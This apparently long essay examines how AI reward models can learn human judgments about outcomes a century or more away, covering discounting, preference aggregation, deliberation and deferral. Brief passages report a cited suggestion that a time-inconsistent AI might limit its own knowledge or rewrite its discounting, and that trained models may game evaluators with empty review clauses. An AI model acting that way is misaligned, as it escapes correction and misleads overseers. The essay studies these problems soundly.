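Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the wording of the instructions, the evaluator's identity or the standard she had in mind. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the share of evaluators who prefer it to another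 option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options appears equally often.

Adding a third option can therefore reverse the reward model's ranking of programmes A and B. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer A, which saves 100 lives now, to B, which saves 200 in a century. The developer then adds programme D, which saves 150 lives in a century. Everyone prefers B to D, so the 60% prefer A to both, and the other 40% prefer both to A. Averaged over comparisons with the other two programmes, 60% of evaluators prefer A. The average for B is 70%, because 40% prefer it to A and 100% prefer it to D. The reward model will now score B above A, even though most evaluators still prefer A.

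Evaluators who understand this have a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer D to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would rank first again. Some evaluators may already answer strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

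Comparisons also leave out how much each option matters to each evaluator. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are too well off to need information about grants for low-income students and mildly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs. The team proved that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons alone, however many it uses. A minority who think a leaking waste repository would be a catastrophe could lose in the same way to a majority who slightly prefer the cheaper design.

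Their partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a data set in which evaluators had judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The share of variation in scores that came from the answers themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, a sign that the evaluators had applied different standards. The same method might reveal that two wordings of a question about 2126 lead to different scores, but it couldn't show which wording to trust.

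### From one century to five

Depending on the question, people in the surveys treated one present life as equal to 44, 3.24 or 1 lives a century from now. A model that learned a constant discount rate from one of these answers would raise that ratio to the fifth power when judging an outcome 500 years away.

| Future lives equal to one present life, at 100 years | At 500 years, constant rate | At 500 years, hyperbola |
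|---|---|---|
| 44 | about 165 million | 216 |
| 3.24 | 357 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Different survey questions already produce very different answers over one century, and the gap becomes enormous over five. Someone who equates one life today with 44 lives in 100 years could equate it with either 165 million or 216 lives in 500 years, depending on the shape of their discount curve, which a single answer doesn't reveal.

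Data from shorter delays may not identify the right curve either. A hyperbola with k at 0.2 a year matches the medians of 3, 6 and 11 lives that Cropper and colleagues found in their survey at 10, 25 and 50 years. But it predicts 21 lives at 100 years, where the actual median was 44. Since a curve that fit this well failed when the horizon doubled, there is little reason to trust one at five times the longest delay in the data.

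A real reward model has no explicit discount curve, so its scores for outcomes in 2526 depend on the patterns it learned in training. A developer can measure how the model discounts future outcomes by changing only the date in otherwise identical questions, and then compare the results with people's direct answers. A reward model that scored one present life above 100 million lives in 2526 would conflict with the answers of everyone in SoGive's British survey who chose to save 1,000 people 500 years from now over one person today.

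### What choices can't show about values

A developer might hope to identify which judgments were mistakes and train on the underlying values. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. It requires a model of how people turn goals into choices, including the mistakes they make.

A model can infer preferences from inconsistent choices when the errors take a known form. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates a diner who discounts hyperbolically and can eat at a doughnut shop or a vegetarian café. If she is naive about her own impatience, she sets off for the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in, whereas a sophisticated diner foresees this and takes a longer route. The researchers' program inferred the diner's preferences, beliefs and discounting together. After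 a diner had chosen doughnuts twice and the café once, it gave a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café. A version that left out time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

The program could reach its answer only because the researchers had included temptation among the possible explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) modelled behaviour without any assumption about errors, using a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. An evaluator who picks programme A may want A and choose well, want B and choose badly, or want nothing in particular and always click on the first option.

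Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Any sensible account of her wants and biases can be reversed, so that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and acts against her wants. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour and takes hardly any longer to write down. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest, such as one in which every action a person takes is exactly what she wants. These results hold when the accounts are written in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argued, but did not prove, that an account most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

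Watching more behaviour doesn't help, because each of these accounts already predicts all of it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a developer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Treating a pure time preference of 1% a year as either an error or a value is such an assumption.

Later work has examined what a developer could infer under particular assumptions. Lang and Forré's method, for example, adds a model of what evaluators believe. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, assumed far more. In their analysis, the developer knows exactly how a person discounts the future and how random her errors are, and has unlimited observations of her choices, but even this information can be insufficient.

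Suppose a person values a benefit at half as much if it comes one step later. She usually chooses a benefit worth 7 now over a certain plan. The plan might be worth 5 immediately or 10 one step later. She would value it at 5 today in either case, so her choices would look the same. Now suppose an AI system plans on her behalf but gives the next step a weight of 0.9. If the plan is worth 5 immediately, the system also chooses the 7. If the plan is worth 10 one step later, the system values it at 9 and overrules her. Observing her make this same choice more times wouldn't show which of the two the plan is worth.

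Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps, whenever the system weighs the next step differently from the person. A developer therefore can't count on recovering a hyperbolic discounter's values by removing the discounting from her choices. But the theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment. In the example, the developer could resolve the ambiguity by also asking whether she would choose the plan over the other benefit if both benefits arrived at the same later date. A developer asking about 2126 could likewise have evaluators compare outcomes that all occur in 2126.

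Even complete knowledge of a person's values and how she discounts the future may not settle what to do for her. In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and the benefit a step later 30. If she gives the current step a weight of 1 and the next two weights of 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan has a value of −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, so she should join. Once she is at the gym, exercising has a value of −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home. A system could hold her to the original plan, which her initial preferences support, or it could predict the reversal and advise her not to join, which her later preferences support.

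An AI system that adopted human time preferences could also face conflicts between its current and future preferences. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) suggests that such a system might try to constrain its future choices, for instance by limiting what it will know, or rewrite its own discounting so that it sticks to its current plan.

### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

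Screening out every inconsistent evaluator would not guarantee consistent scores. If one judge discounts the future at a constant 1% a year and another at a constant 5%, each is consistent, but a developer who averages the weights they give to later lives can still get inconsistent scores.

| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% |
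| 100 years | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0.003 | 1.1% |

The implied rate falls because the impatient judge gives almost no weight to distant lives, so changes in the average between distant dates depend increasingly on the patient judge.

Combining the valuations of a patient judge and an impatient one can make the pair reverse a decision that neither would reverse alone. Suppose they must choose between saving 100 lives at one date and 250 lives 50 years later. If the first date is a century away, the 100 lives count as 19 and the 250 as 28, so the pair plans to save the 250. A century later, the 100 lives count as 100 and the 250 as only 86, so the pair saves the 100. Throughout, the patient judge favours saving the 250 and the impatient judge favours saving the 100.

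Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) showed that adding up the preferences of people with different discount rates always produces this kind of bias towards the present. If people's yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average discount function is exactly a hyperbola. A falling discount rate in pooled data therefore doesn't show that any individual's rate falls. The medians from Cropper and colleagues are better evidence about individuals. If every respondent had discounted at a constant rate, the median rate would have been about the same at every delay, but it fell as the delay grew.

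Other ways of combining preferences don't avoid the problem. Jackson and Yariv studied groups whose members share one stream of outcomes and discount it exponentially, but not all at the same rate. They proved that if a group's combined ranking respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent, it must follow one member and ignore everyone else. They also ran laboratory experiments in which people chose payments for others who had different discount rates. Three-quarters of the people choosing were biased towards the present, and under 2% were time-consistent.

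In the last week of his life, the economist Kenneth Arrow described an impossibility theorem about environmental policy. *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (Milgrom, 2024) completes the proof. It also shows that when people have different discount rates, a policy that takes every opportunity to make everyone better off must follow a single person's preferences.

Millner and Heal (2018) point out in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that Jackson and Yariv's theorem depends on a strict definition of time consistency. That definition requires the group to weigh delays the same way whenever it decides, a property Halevy calls time invariance. A group that drops this requirement can keep to its plans if each member's influence shrinks over time at that member's own discount rate. After a century, the judge with the 5% rate would have less than 2% of the influence.

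That solution works badly over a century, because the original judges will be dead. Millner and Heal themselves think time invariance may be more realistic when different generations make the decisions. The people of 2126 will presumably give full weight to their own impatient members, whatever the judges of 2026 planned.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves a similar result for the reward functions used in reinforcement learning. These are usually Markovian, meaning that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. The proof assumes that preferences under each objective, and under their combination, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty and never lead to reversing a plan. It also assumes that two options are equally good under the combination whenever they are equally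 good under every objective. If the objectives can have different discount rates, no Markovian reward function can represent such a combination.

His example is an agent that values both work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day and loses half its value with each day's delay, while work is worth 0.3 a day and loses a tenth of its value with each day's delay. Working every day is worth 3.00 in total, and playing today before working every day after that is worth 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it does the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00 in total.

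Pitis's remedy is to have the agent keep track of the past and reduce each objective's weight at that objective's own discount rate. Millner and Heal found the same rule for groups. But an agent using it would follow the first generation's preferences forever, which Pitis thinks is wrong. He proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", in which current preferences gradually replace earlier ones.

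These results matter less for a chatbot that answers one question than for an agent that manages a repository or an investment fund for decades. The conflict disappears if all evaluators have the same discount rate, including zero. When rates differ, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest that a system could satisfy different people at different times, like an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. But a country may dig only one repository, so the people who lose that decision can't count on getting their way next time.

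### What do language models choose?

Language models already show time preferences, and these can spread when developers use models as evaluators. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later better than an exponential curve did. The hyperbolic fit was better for more capable models, so they were closer to the human pattern, not to the exponential curve economists use as a benchmark.

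The models may produce this curve for at least three reasons. They may have learned from text by people who discount hyperbolically, or from text by many people who each discount at a different constant rate, or their answers may account for the risk that a later payment never arrives. The curve alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and only the first would mean that the models had copied an inconsistency in individual people.

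In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Claude models switched abruptly to the long-term option at ten years. A smooth discount curve would not produce such a switch, so the models may have been following something like a rule about what counts as long-term.

A model's consistency is much easier to test than a person's, because a developer can ask the model the same question in thousands of wordings and with any delay. But a model that passed every test might just be consistently applying one discount rate from its training data. Its judgments would still not be evidence of what people value or should value.

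### Does training evaluators measure their values or make them?

A developer could train evaluators to judge in the way the reward model assumes, instead of correcting inconsistent judgments afterwards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid and collects points. Participants learned what everything was worth and then compared pairs of short routes.

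The researchers steered them towards one of two standards: the number of points collected along the route, or regret, meaning how far the moves fell short of the best ones available. The two standards can rank routes differently, because a route that picks up a coin may earn more points for now than one that heads straight for a much larger prize.

Showing people each route's points or regret made their choices fit that standard better. Teaching them to work out the figures themselves also helped, in an experiment with ten people in each group. But a closer fit didn't always produce a better reward model. Training people to use regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often, while training them to count points gave comparatively poor results. When participants learned a standard in one game and then judged routes in another, the training to count points carried over but the training in regret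 did not. The researchers suspect that learning regret, the harder standard, and then a new game tired people out.

The researchers say that their methods change how people express their values, not the values themselves. That claim is plausible in the game, where everyone had learned the same point values and the researchers could check whether the reward model recovered them. Nobody has correct values for lives in 2126 to check a reward model against. If a developer teaches evaluators to discount future lives at 1% a year, they will choose programme A over programme B. At 0.5%, they will choose B. Both data sets would be almost perfectly consistent, and a reward model trained on either would recover the rate the developer had taught.

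Other kinds of training leave the value judgment to the evaluator. A developer could teach people to state their forecast separately from how much they care about the result, or to notice when they have ignored the number of lives. Such lessons may not change what people value. When Coleman and colleagues taught participants to multiply probability by harm, the participants' priorities did not change. The broken-bottle exercise, which told participants what to conclude, did raise their reported concern for the future.

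An experiment could help show whether training evaluators measures their values or creates them. Researchers would randomly assign evaluators to two courses. One would teach them to fill in the number of lives that makes two programmes equivalent, and the other to choose between programmes. Neither would mention a discount rate. Both groups would then judge programmes they hadn't seen in training. If their answers implied similar discount rates, the courses would probably be measuring something the evaluators already believed, although a bias common to both courses could also produce agreement. If one group's answers implied 1.2% a year and the other's 3.8%, as answers to these two kinds of question did in the surveys, the training would have given each group practice at its method without removing the method's influence on their answers.

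## Would longer and better-informed deliberation give judgments worth learning from?

If developers teach evaluators a standard for judging outcomes in 2126, the data will reflect that standard. Developers could instead give evaluators more facts, more time and other people to argue with, then ask again without telling them what to conclude. Learning from idealized deliberation means training on the judgments people would reach under these better conditions rather than on their first answers.

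A developer seeking longer and better-informed deliberation might want to know what one person would judge with full information, or what a group would conclude after discussion. Nobody has full information and discussion is slow, so the developer might settle for a model's prediction of either.

These targets can differ. The evaluator chose programme A, which saves 100 lives now, over programme B, which saves 200 in a century, because she feared a later government would abandon B. With full information, she would know B's real chance of lasting. In a group, she might meet someone who understands the law that protects B, or give way to a confident person who doesn't. A model might wrongly predict that she would switch to B.

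### From extrapolated wishes to training data

The best-known version of the idea in AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for the box he thinks holds it, but the diamond is in the other box, so giving him the one he asked for wouldn't give him what he wants.

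Most wishes are harder to work out than Fred's, and Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of the difficulty. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Fred's distance is short because he would accept the correction about the diamond at once. If it were long, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

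The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and agreement would depend on how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than steering towards a specific future. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

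In a June 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky corrected a reader who had described humanity's collective volition as data for the AI to use. He wrote that the AI would instead define itself as an approximation to that volition. It would have to work out the result of a deliberation that never took place, so there would be no preference data to learn from and no real result to compare its answer with.

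More practical methods begin with real people. The simplest is to collect the usual comparisons after a discussion, but this takes a lot of labor. If groups of eight spent two hours on each of the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, the discussions would take about 528,000 person-hours.

Having people agree on written principles is cheaper. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. But voting on short statements online involves little of the discussion that is supposed to improve people's judgments.

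The remaining option is prediction. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a language model that mediates between members of a small group. Each member writes an opinion, and the model drafts statements for the whole group. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The members then criticise the top-ranked draft, and the language model revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the process left groups less divided.

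Tessler's reward model learns to predict what a group will endorse, which may not be what its members would conclude with better information. A statement on nuclear waste could win everyone's support by leaving out how much weight to give people living in 2126. Also, the groups in the study discussed British political questions such as immigration and the minimum wage, not the next century.

Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model toward the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were all language models. Simulating an assembly is fast and cheap, but agreement among simulated citizens is evidence about real ones only if the simulation predicts how real citizens change their minds. Researchers can test such predictions against discussions that last a weekend, but not against a thousand years of reflection.

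### What happens when somebody speaks for the unborn?

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed Future Design, a programme that represents people who don't exist yet in present decisions. Some participants act as an "imaginary future generation" and argue on its behalf.

In the first experiment, groups of three students played a money game, taking turns as successive generations. Each group had ten minutes to decide how much to take. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen, and later groups faced the same choice with whatever remained. In some sequences, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* that 60% of groups with such a representative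 chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28% of groups without one.

The representatives were following the researchers' instructions, so we can learn little from their own votes. Of the other two members in each group, about 54% ended up favouring the smaller sum, compared with 28% of students in groups without a representative. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group could see what earlier groups in its sequence had chosen, and there were only 12 sequences.

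The game also leaves out most of what makes 2126 hard to judge. Everyone knew exactly how much the later groups stood to lose, and that those groups wanted more money. The representative made it harder to forget the people who would bear the cost, but she supplied no new facts.

Imagining the perspective of future generations can also lead people to choose more sustainably when they decide alone. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), 97 people each played 36 versions of a similar game alone. Before deciding, 42 of them imagined belonging to the next generation and said what they would ask of the present one. They chose the sustainable option 44.5% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the other 55.

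That 11-point gap may understate the effect. By chance, only a third of those who took the future's side generally tended to share with others, compared with 55% of the rest. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated the effect at about 16 points. But when they compared people instead of pooling all 3,492 choices, the unadjusted difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

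The effect may extend to real policies. Kuo and colleagues surveyed 950 people in Taiwan about carbon taxes. Half first answered five open questions about future generations and took on the role of a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over no tax by 11%. Both halves had read the same forecasts of each policy's effects, so the role changed how people used the information. However, nobody had to pay anything as a result of their choice.

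In Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, residents discussed public housing and public buildings over three sessions in 2017. They spoke first as themselves and a month later as residents of 2050, wearing festival coats to remind them of the role. In the last session they could choose either point of view. Their answers showed a shift towards looking at the present from outside, and many seemed to hold both viewpoints at once. But the study had no comparison group, and only 20 of the original 26 people answered the final questionnaire.

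There is little evidence on how long such changes last. Interviews with participants in similar workshops suggested that the effects persisted for some time, and Kuo and colleagues cite research in which people made lasting changes to their diets. People who enjoyed a workshop may be more eager than others to say it changed them.

The method doesn't work everywhere. Shahen and colleagues write that adding an imaginary representative was ineffective in Bangladesh, but Kuo and colleagues say the research there found a significant effect in rural areas and little effect in cities. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in which imagining future generations didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

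Participants' choices also depend on whose future they have in mind. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* used the same kind of game with 1,393 people, and with 1,781 more in a study of Japan and China. Participants acted more sustainably when future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when the other group would. A representative of "the people of 2126" may therefore speak mostly for her own country's descendants. She also has to guess what they will want, and they can't correct or replace her. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, argues that representation of future generations is likely to remain inadequate.

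### Do groups end up agreeing?

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together to discuss the issue with the help of briefing papers and experts, and survey them again. In eight such polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent two weekends on climate change in 2017, and 80% of its members then said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities.

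Participants in these events got facts, expert answers and discussion together, so it's impossible to tell from the totals which of these mattered. Everyone also heard much the same material. If a briefing leaves out an important consideration, participants at every table will leave it out too, and the group may agree more closely without getting any nearer to the right answer. Giving separate groups briefings by rival authors would help expose such omissions.

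Discussion doesn't always bring people's views closer together either. It barely changed the forecasters' views in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Texan customers could look up what wind power cost, but the forecasters had no comparable way to settle how dangerous AI would be by 2100.

People may agree on values more easily when asked what to avoid. In the seven-country survey by Hiromitsu and colleagues, support for principles about fair distribution varied more between countries than support for principles about preventing harm. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that preventing an outcome should take less agreement than aiming for one. A developer might learn from deliberating groups that nobody should poison the groundwater of 2126, but not how much to spend on protecting it.

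### Is there one answer at the end of reflection?

So far, the problems have been practical. Some philosophers doubt that there is a fixed answer for even perfect deliberation to find.

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued against theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. You may have to live a life to know what it is like. Somebody who has been a monk may no longer be able to feel what ambition is like for a politician, so one person may be unable to understand every relevant experience at once. If she has the experiences one after another, the order may affect how she judges them. And if she changes enough to understand them all, it's unclear why her wishes should have authority over the person she used to be.

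*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the last difficulty by comparing a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know how a huge random board in a mathematical game will develop. Education could turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, but it's hard to say whether that would reveal what the hunter-gatherer had wanted all along or create new wants.

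The order of arguments could affect how evaluators compare programmes A and B, even if they hear only two arguments. Suppose an evaluator gives a life in 2126 half the weight of a present one, so that the programmes tie. One argument is that birth dates are morally arbitrary, so the weight should be 1. The other is that nearness creates special duties, so the weight should be 0.1. She moves halfway towards any proposed weight within 0.5 of her current one and dismisses anything further away as absurd.

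Her choice depends on the order in which she hears the same arguments. If she hears the argument for equal weight first, she moves to 0.75. The conclusion of the argument about nearness is then 0.65 away, so she dismisses it and chooses B, which she values at 150 present lives. If she hears the argument about nearness first, she moves to 0.3. Equal weight is then 0.7 away, so she dismisses it and chooses A, because she values B at only 60 present lives.

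A defender could reply that an ideal deliberator wouldn't dismiss arguments so quickly. But someone would still have to say how she would weigh them, including whether she should trust her reactions to particular cases more than a simple general principle, and whether she should imagine the victims vividly or stay detached. Those choices can also affect the result.

The developer could let each person choose how to be idealized, but people may be as unsure about that as they are about 2126, and they can make mistakes about it. Asking what procedure they would choose if they were idealized is circular, because idealizing them already requires a procedure. Their endorsement afterwards isn't enough either, since someone who has been effectively brainwashed will probably endorse the brainwashing.

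One reply is that different ways of reflecting may reach the same judgments. Nobody has to define ideal reflection exactly if almost every sensible version of it condemns poisoning a city. Where the versions disagree, Yudkowsky's proposal treats the disagreement as "spread" and leaves options open. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes setting up an AI's values by superposing "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species", which allows for more than one end point from the start.

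Another reply is to idealize the evaluator's judgment less. Yudkowsky recommends that people helping a friend go no further than the friend would readily agree to. An evaluator who reads how the law protects B, changes her answer, and can explain why is still recognisably the same person. Her second answer is therefore easier to trust, but idealizing this little corrects only mistakes that she can recognise with a little help.

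The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how different its roles can be in a theory of what is good for someone. If ideal reflection is supposed to define what is good, several possible end points are a serious problem, but for a developer who only wants better evidence than a first answer, it is enough that most of them are improvements.

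### A conflict that more thought can't remove

Sometimes a person's judgments conflict so directly that no amount of reflection would let the person keep them all. The clearest cases come from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people.

Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a three-step proof that works with small numbers. Suppose a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, a life at 100 is excellent, and lives from 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

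| Future | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| X | 10 people at 101 and 1,990 at 1 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Y | 2,000 people at 2 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Z | 2,000 people at 3 | 6,000 | 3 |

X seems at least as good as W, because the original ten people are better off and the new people have lives worth living. Y seems at least as good as X, because it is perfectly equal, has a higher total, and improves the lives of 1,990 badly off people while worsening the lives of ten. Z is better than Y, because everyone in it is better off. So Z must be better than W. But many people find that conclusion, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, very hard to accept. They think ten excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living.

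At least one of the four judgments must be given up. Some philosophers accept that Z is better than W, but Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) presents a theorem meant to trouble them too. It starts from different principles and concludes something close to the view that many barely good lives, plus any number of terrible ones, can be better than a population of excellent lives. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by weakening the result slightly. It doesn't help to give up the assumption that "better than" is transitive (if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third), because Arrhenius's *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows that versions of the theorems hold without it.

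Simon Knutsson denies that every theory in the field is unsatisfactory. He thinks the dispute comes mainly from differences in people's intuitions and background ideas, such as whether happiness for some can make up for suffering in others. If he is right, careful people may still reach different conclusions after considering the same theorems.

Suppose three evaluators reflect until each is perfectly consistent. The first ranks futures by total welfare, and so accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. The second ranks them by average welfare, and so denies that X is as good as W. The third gives priority to excellent lives, and so denies that Y is as good as X.

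| Evaluator | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | Z, Y, X, W |
| Average welfare | W, Z, Y, X |
| Excellent lives first | X, W, Z, Y |

Two of the three evaluators prefer X to W, two prefer Y to X, all three prefer Z to Y, and two prefer W to Z. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the pooled data are still inconsistent even though reflection has made each evaluator's own preferences consistent.

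A standard reward model would hide the circle. If the training data contained every pair equally often, the model would rank the futures by their Borda counts, which are 67% for Z, 56% for W, 44% for X and 33% for Y. Z would come first, although two of the three evaluators think Z is worse than W.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that developers can't escape impossibility theorems by learning values from people instead of writing them down. The same conflicts will appear in supervisors' choices, and any system that produces a single complete ranking has to override some of those choices. Eckersley would rather build the uncertainty into the system's objective.

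One way to do this is to let the system treat some pairs as incomparable. It has to leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it.

The other way is to give each judgment a probability of being wrong. Every possible ranking of W, X, Y and Z contradicts at least one of the four judgments, so these probabilities must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. In general, when n judgments form a circle, at least one has a 1/n or greater chance of being wrong. The minimum is higher in this example because nobody should doubt that Z is better than Y. The probabilities for the other three judgments must then add up to at least 100%, so at least one must be a third or more.

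A system that is uncertain in this way needs a rule for acting. Eckersley's suggestions include asking for human supervision unless one option leads by a set margin, searching further for a clearly better option, and choosing at random among the well-supported ones. He admits that none of these is ideal. Supervisors may also be as uncertain as the system.

Evaluators also need a way to report that they are torn. According to Eckersley, existing systems take "I can't say" to mean either that the person doesn't know the answer or that the options are about equally good. A follow-up question can help distinguish being torn from thinking the options are equal. If an evaluator can't choose between W and Z, the developer can raise everyone in W from 100 to 101. If she thought the two futures were exactly equal, she should now prefer W. If she is torn between quality and quantity, one extra point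 probably won't help her choose.

These conflicts don't affect every decision about the distant future. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* raises the possibility that rival theories all recommend the same climate policy, which would make the paradoxes irrelevant in practice. For instance, all three evaluators here prefer Z to Y. But policies on human extinction, or on how many people should ever live, are much more likely to divide them.

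### Which judgments could a developer use?

Deliberation would probably help most when evaluators have overlooked a fact. The evaluator who chose A because she feared for B's survival could read the law and question the people who wrote it. Deliberation could also weaken framing effects, since a group can compare both descriptions of the same programme and ask why they had felt different. In each case, the developer can check whether the evaluator can say what changed her mind.

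Deliberation can't supply feedback that nobody has. A group might correct one member's arithmetic about B's chances, but it can't learn through discussion whether B lasted the century.

An evaluator who chose A because of a pure time preference of 1% a year may keep that preference after hearing every argument against it. An evaluator who thinks a government owes more to its own citizens may likewise keep that view. Deliberation would then give the developer a clearer record of the conflict, which is worth having, but would not resolve it.

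To find out whether deliberation settles a question, developers could put it to many separate groups, vary the order of the arguments and who writes the briefings, and ask every member again a month later. If 36 of 40 groups conclude that a country should keep permanent records of where its nuclear waste lies, and most members still think so after a month, that conclusion is reasonable to train on. A 21 to 19 split on whether to bury the waste at all would not give developers a clear conclusion to train on.

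Reinforcement learning amplifies small gaps in score. A model that started with even odds and was fully trained on that split, with a penalty strength of 0.1, would recommend burial 73% of the time. If the developer labelled the question as unresolved, they could instead train the model to explain what divided the groups.

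## Can the decisions be left to later and better-placed judges?

Deferral means asking evaluators to judge features of a plan that they can examine now, rather than rank distant outcomes. These features include whether later people could reverse the plan, what reversing it would cost, and whether anyone would notice a mistake in time. For example, forty groups that split 21 to 19 on whether to bury nuclear waste might still agree on whether people in 2060 could dig it up again. A developer could train an AI on that agreement and leave the choice between burial and storage to later people who will know more.

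### How would the question change?

Suppose programme A saves 100 lives now, and programme B is a sea wall that saves 200 lives in a century but doesn't have to be started until 2060. The developer could defer the choice between them and ask only whether paying for A now would stop people in 2060 from building the wall. It wouldn't if the land stays free and the later government can afford the work. The model can then learn to recommend A together with a rule that keeps the land clear, without anyone having to decide how much a life in 2126 counts.

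Leaving the wall to later judges works only because it can be built later. If the government must build it this year or never, funding the wall lets 100 people die now, funding A lets 200 die in a century, and later judges can't reverse either choice. Evaluators would again have to compare the 100 lives with the 200.

Deferral can also make a plan less likely to succeed. A law against abandoning B would reassure the evaluator who feared that a later government would abandon it, but later people would lose the power to decide. If the plan were instead reviewed every 20 years, they could decide for themselves, and she would again have reason to worry. Evaluators who rate plans only on how easily later people can change them will favour the version of B that is easiest to abandon.

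The main advantage of judgments about reversibility is that people can check some of them. For example, engineers can bury a canister, wait five years and try to retrieve it. The overseer in *MONA* has to estimate how much good each step will eventually do, but under deferral she would estimate only whether people could still correct the step.

Training would still reward a model for looking good to evaluators. The model could learn to add a review clause to every plan because evaluators like such clauses, even where a review could no longer change anything. Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge reversibility more consistently than they judge distant outcomes. Framing effects are likely here too. Evaluators might rate a plan higher when the question describes it as keeping options open than when it describes the same plan as putting off a decision.

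### What do developers already ask for?

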